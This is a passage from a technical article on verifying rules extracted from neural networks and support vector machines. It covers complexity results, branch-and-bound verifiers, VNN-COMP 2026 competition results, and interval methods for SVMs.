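The output is 1 only if every clause has the value 1. The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1".

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
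| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input 1, 0, 0 refutes the rule and also solves the puzzle by making A true and B and C false. Fractional inputs can refute the rule too, but rounding them always gives a solution. A clause can only reach 1 if at least one of its three values is positive, and a positive value rounds to "true". The rule therefore fails exactly when the formula has a solution.

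Each of the three clauses excludes a different one of the eight true/false combinations of A, B and C, which leaves five solutions. All eight possible clauses together would exclude every combination, and the rule would hold. The network for the three-clause formula needs only 28 ReLUs, and its size grows in proportion to the formula, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. The rule stays equally simple, so a short rule isn't necessarily easy to prove.

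Golea's 1996 hardness result, which Zhou and Diederich both cite, is about finding rules. Many problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Wurm's result means that extracted rules don't generally have this advantage, since even a correct guess can be very hard to confirm. Zhou observes that learning rules from data is often just as intractable as extracting them, but this similarity doesn't extend to checking, because anyone can check a rule against a fixed set of 1,000 examples by going through them.

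### Contradictions and gaps

Wurm also studies whole sets of rules, without reference to a particular network. A set is "consistent" if some network could satisfy all its rules, and "exhaustive" if the rules allow at most one output for every input. The box rules that Núñez and colleagues extracted for Iris flowers are neither, because they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

Rules are guaranteed to be consistent if the regions they cover are some distance apart and each rule's conclusion is possible by itself. A network can then output a constant on each region and change gradually in between. In general, though, deciding whether rules are consistent is co-NP-hard (at least as hard as the problems above), even for axis-parallel rules, and so is deciding whether they are exhaustive. A set that contains only monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive, because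 a network with a constant output obeys all of them.

Wurm proves that if a finite, consistent set of axis-parallel, slanted and M-of-N rules determines a ReLU network's output for every input, the network must give the same output everywhere. This is because such rules can express "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 1 and 2" but not "the output equals x". Wherever the output varies, Wurm finds a small box of inputs to which the same rules apply, and adds layers that shift inputs slightly within the box. The altered network computes a different function but still satisfies every rule, because it produces only outputs that the original already produced in that box.

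This matters less for classifiers, because people usually want rules for the label rather than the exact score. The rule "Approve if income is more than 20 plus twice the debt, and otherwise decline" correctly predicts every decision of the bank's one-unit network, although many different scores would be consistent with it.

### How a verifier splits a network into cases

Worst-case hardness doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to check. Verifiers are programs that try to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. Take the earlier two-unit network

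$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

which assigns an input to class 1 when f exceeds 0.5. To check the rule "if both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7, the answer is class 1", a verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Find each unit's range. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ is between 0.6 and 1.4, so the first unit is always on. The second unit receives between −0.4 and 0.4, so it may be on or off, and its output is between 0 and 0.4.
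2. Combine the ranges. The lowest possible f appears to be 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the rule. But this combines the smallest output of the first unit with the largest output of the second, and no input produces both.
3. Split on the undecided unit. If it is off, f = s, which is at least 0.6. If it is on, f = 2 − s, which is also at least 0.6.

The output exceeds 0.5 in both cases, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers. The verifier needed two cases instead of four because the first unit was already decided. With k undecided units, there could be as many as 2ᵏ cases.

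Better bounds can avoid many of these splits. The verifier can bound the second unit's output from above by the straight line 0.5 × (s − 0.6), instead of allowing it any value from 0 to 0.4. Then f is at least s − 2 × 0.5 × (s − 0.6) = 0.6, which proves the rule without a split. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits a unit or an input range in two, calculates tighter bounds for each half, and repeats. The best current tools use this combination, called branch and bound.

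### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results from July 2026. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

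| Networks | Largest size, in parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 35,000 | The formula has no solution | 100 of 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits for given ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 262,000 | If-then rules, monotonicity, resistance to small changes | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 |
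| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | not listed | Same | 38 of 60 |
| Small image transformers | 76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of 1 or −1 | 1.8 million | Same | 36 of 45 |

The 3SAT networks use a construction similar to Wurm's. The formulas had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ combinations, and half of the formulas had a solution. Four tools solved all 100 formulas in less than two minutes each on average. But 100 variables is a small number for programs that specialise in such formulas, so much larger formulas could still be too hard for the verifiers.

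The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units and five inputs, such as the positions of two aircraft. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed every check within 116 seconds.

The aircraft-wear problems are the closest to extracted rules. They include if-then rules that require a part's predicted remaining life to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within given ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the set and found that 45 properties held and 17 didn't.

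The VGG16 result is less relevant to rule extraction than the network's 138 million parameters suggest, because each property covers only slightly altered versions of one image. Most units stay on or stay off throughout such a small region, so few need to be split into separate on and off cases. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger region, where far more units can switch.

A new file format also allows properties that involve several copies of a network, as in Wurm's treatment of monotonicity. Four tools refuted all 50 properties in the "monotonic ACAS Xu" set. Ladner and colleagues had no description of this set, so it is unclear whether anyone expected the properties to hold.

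Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, a leading tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but false proofs would be hard to detect in that set because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other sets. The organisers want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

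Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. Close to the decision surface, rounding can change the answer, so a proof about the exact network might not hold for the program that a bank uses. Some tools, including PyRAT, can allow for rounding in their bounds.

### Support vector machines

Ranzato and Zanella (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* that checking a box is exact for a two-class linear machine if the formula has a single weight per feature. The bank's linear support vector machine computes 0.8 × income − 0.4 × debt − 2.6, with amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. For incomes from 5 to 6 and debts from 1 to 2, the lowest score is 4 − 0.8 − 2.6 = 0.6. The box rule that SVM+Prototypes extracted for borrowers who repaid therefore holds for every applicant it covers.

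The same check can fail if the formula is still a sum over support vectors:

$$0.4(5 \times \text{income} + \text{debt}) - 0.4(3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{debt}) - 2.6$$

The first term is at least 10.4 and the second is at most 8.8, so bounding them separately gives a lowest score of 10.4 − 8.8 − 2.6 = −1. This doesn't show whether the rule holds, because the calculation uses an income of 5 in one term and 6 in the other.

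For support vector machines with curved decision boundaries, Ranzato and Zanella write each feature as a midpoint plus a deviation, such as 5.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. They use the same e wherever that feature appears, so deviations can cancel. Squares and exponentials leave remainders, which they collect in a single error term. In their example, a machine with a squared kernel and four support vectors, calculating the range of each term separately put the score between −9.2 and 12.7. Shared deviations narrowed this to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the class is the same throughout the box because the score is always positive.

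The method never proves a false rule, apart from possible rounding errors that careful software can avoid, but it may fail to prove a true one. It loses further precision with more than two classes because it checks pairs of classes separately and then counts votes. Ranzato and Zanella tested it on support vector machines that classify small images, and proved resistance to small changes for a significantly higher share of images than DeepPoly, a network verifier, did for deep networks. This is weak evidence that support vector machines are easier to verify today, since the comparison used different models and network verifiers have improved greatly since 2019. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other verification method for support vector machines.

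### Models that remain out of reach

The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 problems. For the traffic-sign networks, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding a counterexample rather than proving the property.

Ladner and colleagues describe no networks that are language models, but the closest is a set called safeNLP, in which a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifiers checked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere inside a box drawn around the numbers for reworded versions of a sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, and the property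 held in only 418. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model, so a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box could still get the wrong answer.

Some rules are hard to state precisely enough to check. NeSyViT's rule for recognising bathrooms is easy to read, but nobody can write its condition "no refrigerator" as inequalities on pixels. A verifier might prove that the model answers "bathroom" whenever certain units are off and no earlier rule applies, but it couldn't prove that those units are off whenever the picture contains no refrigerator.
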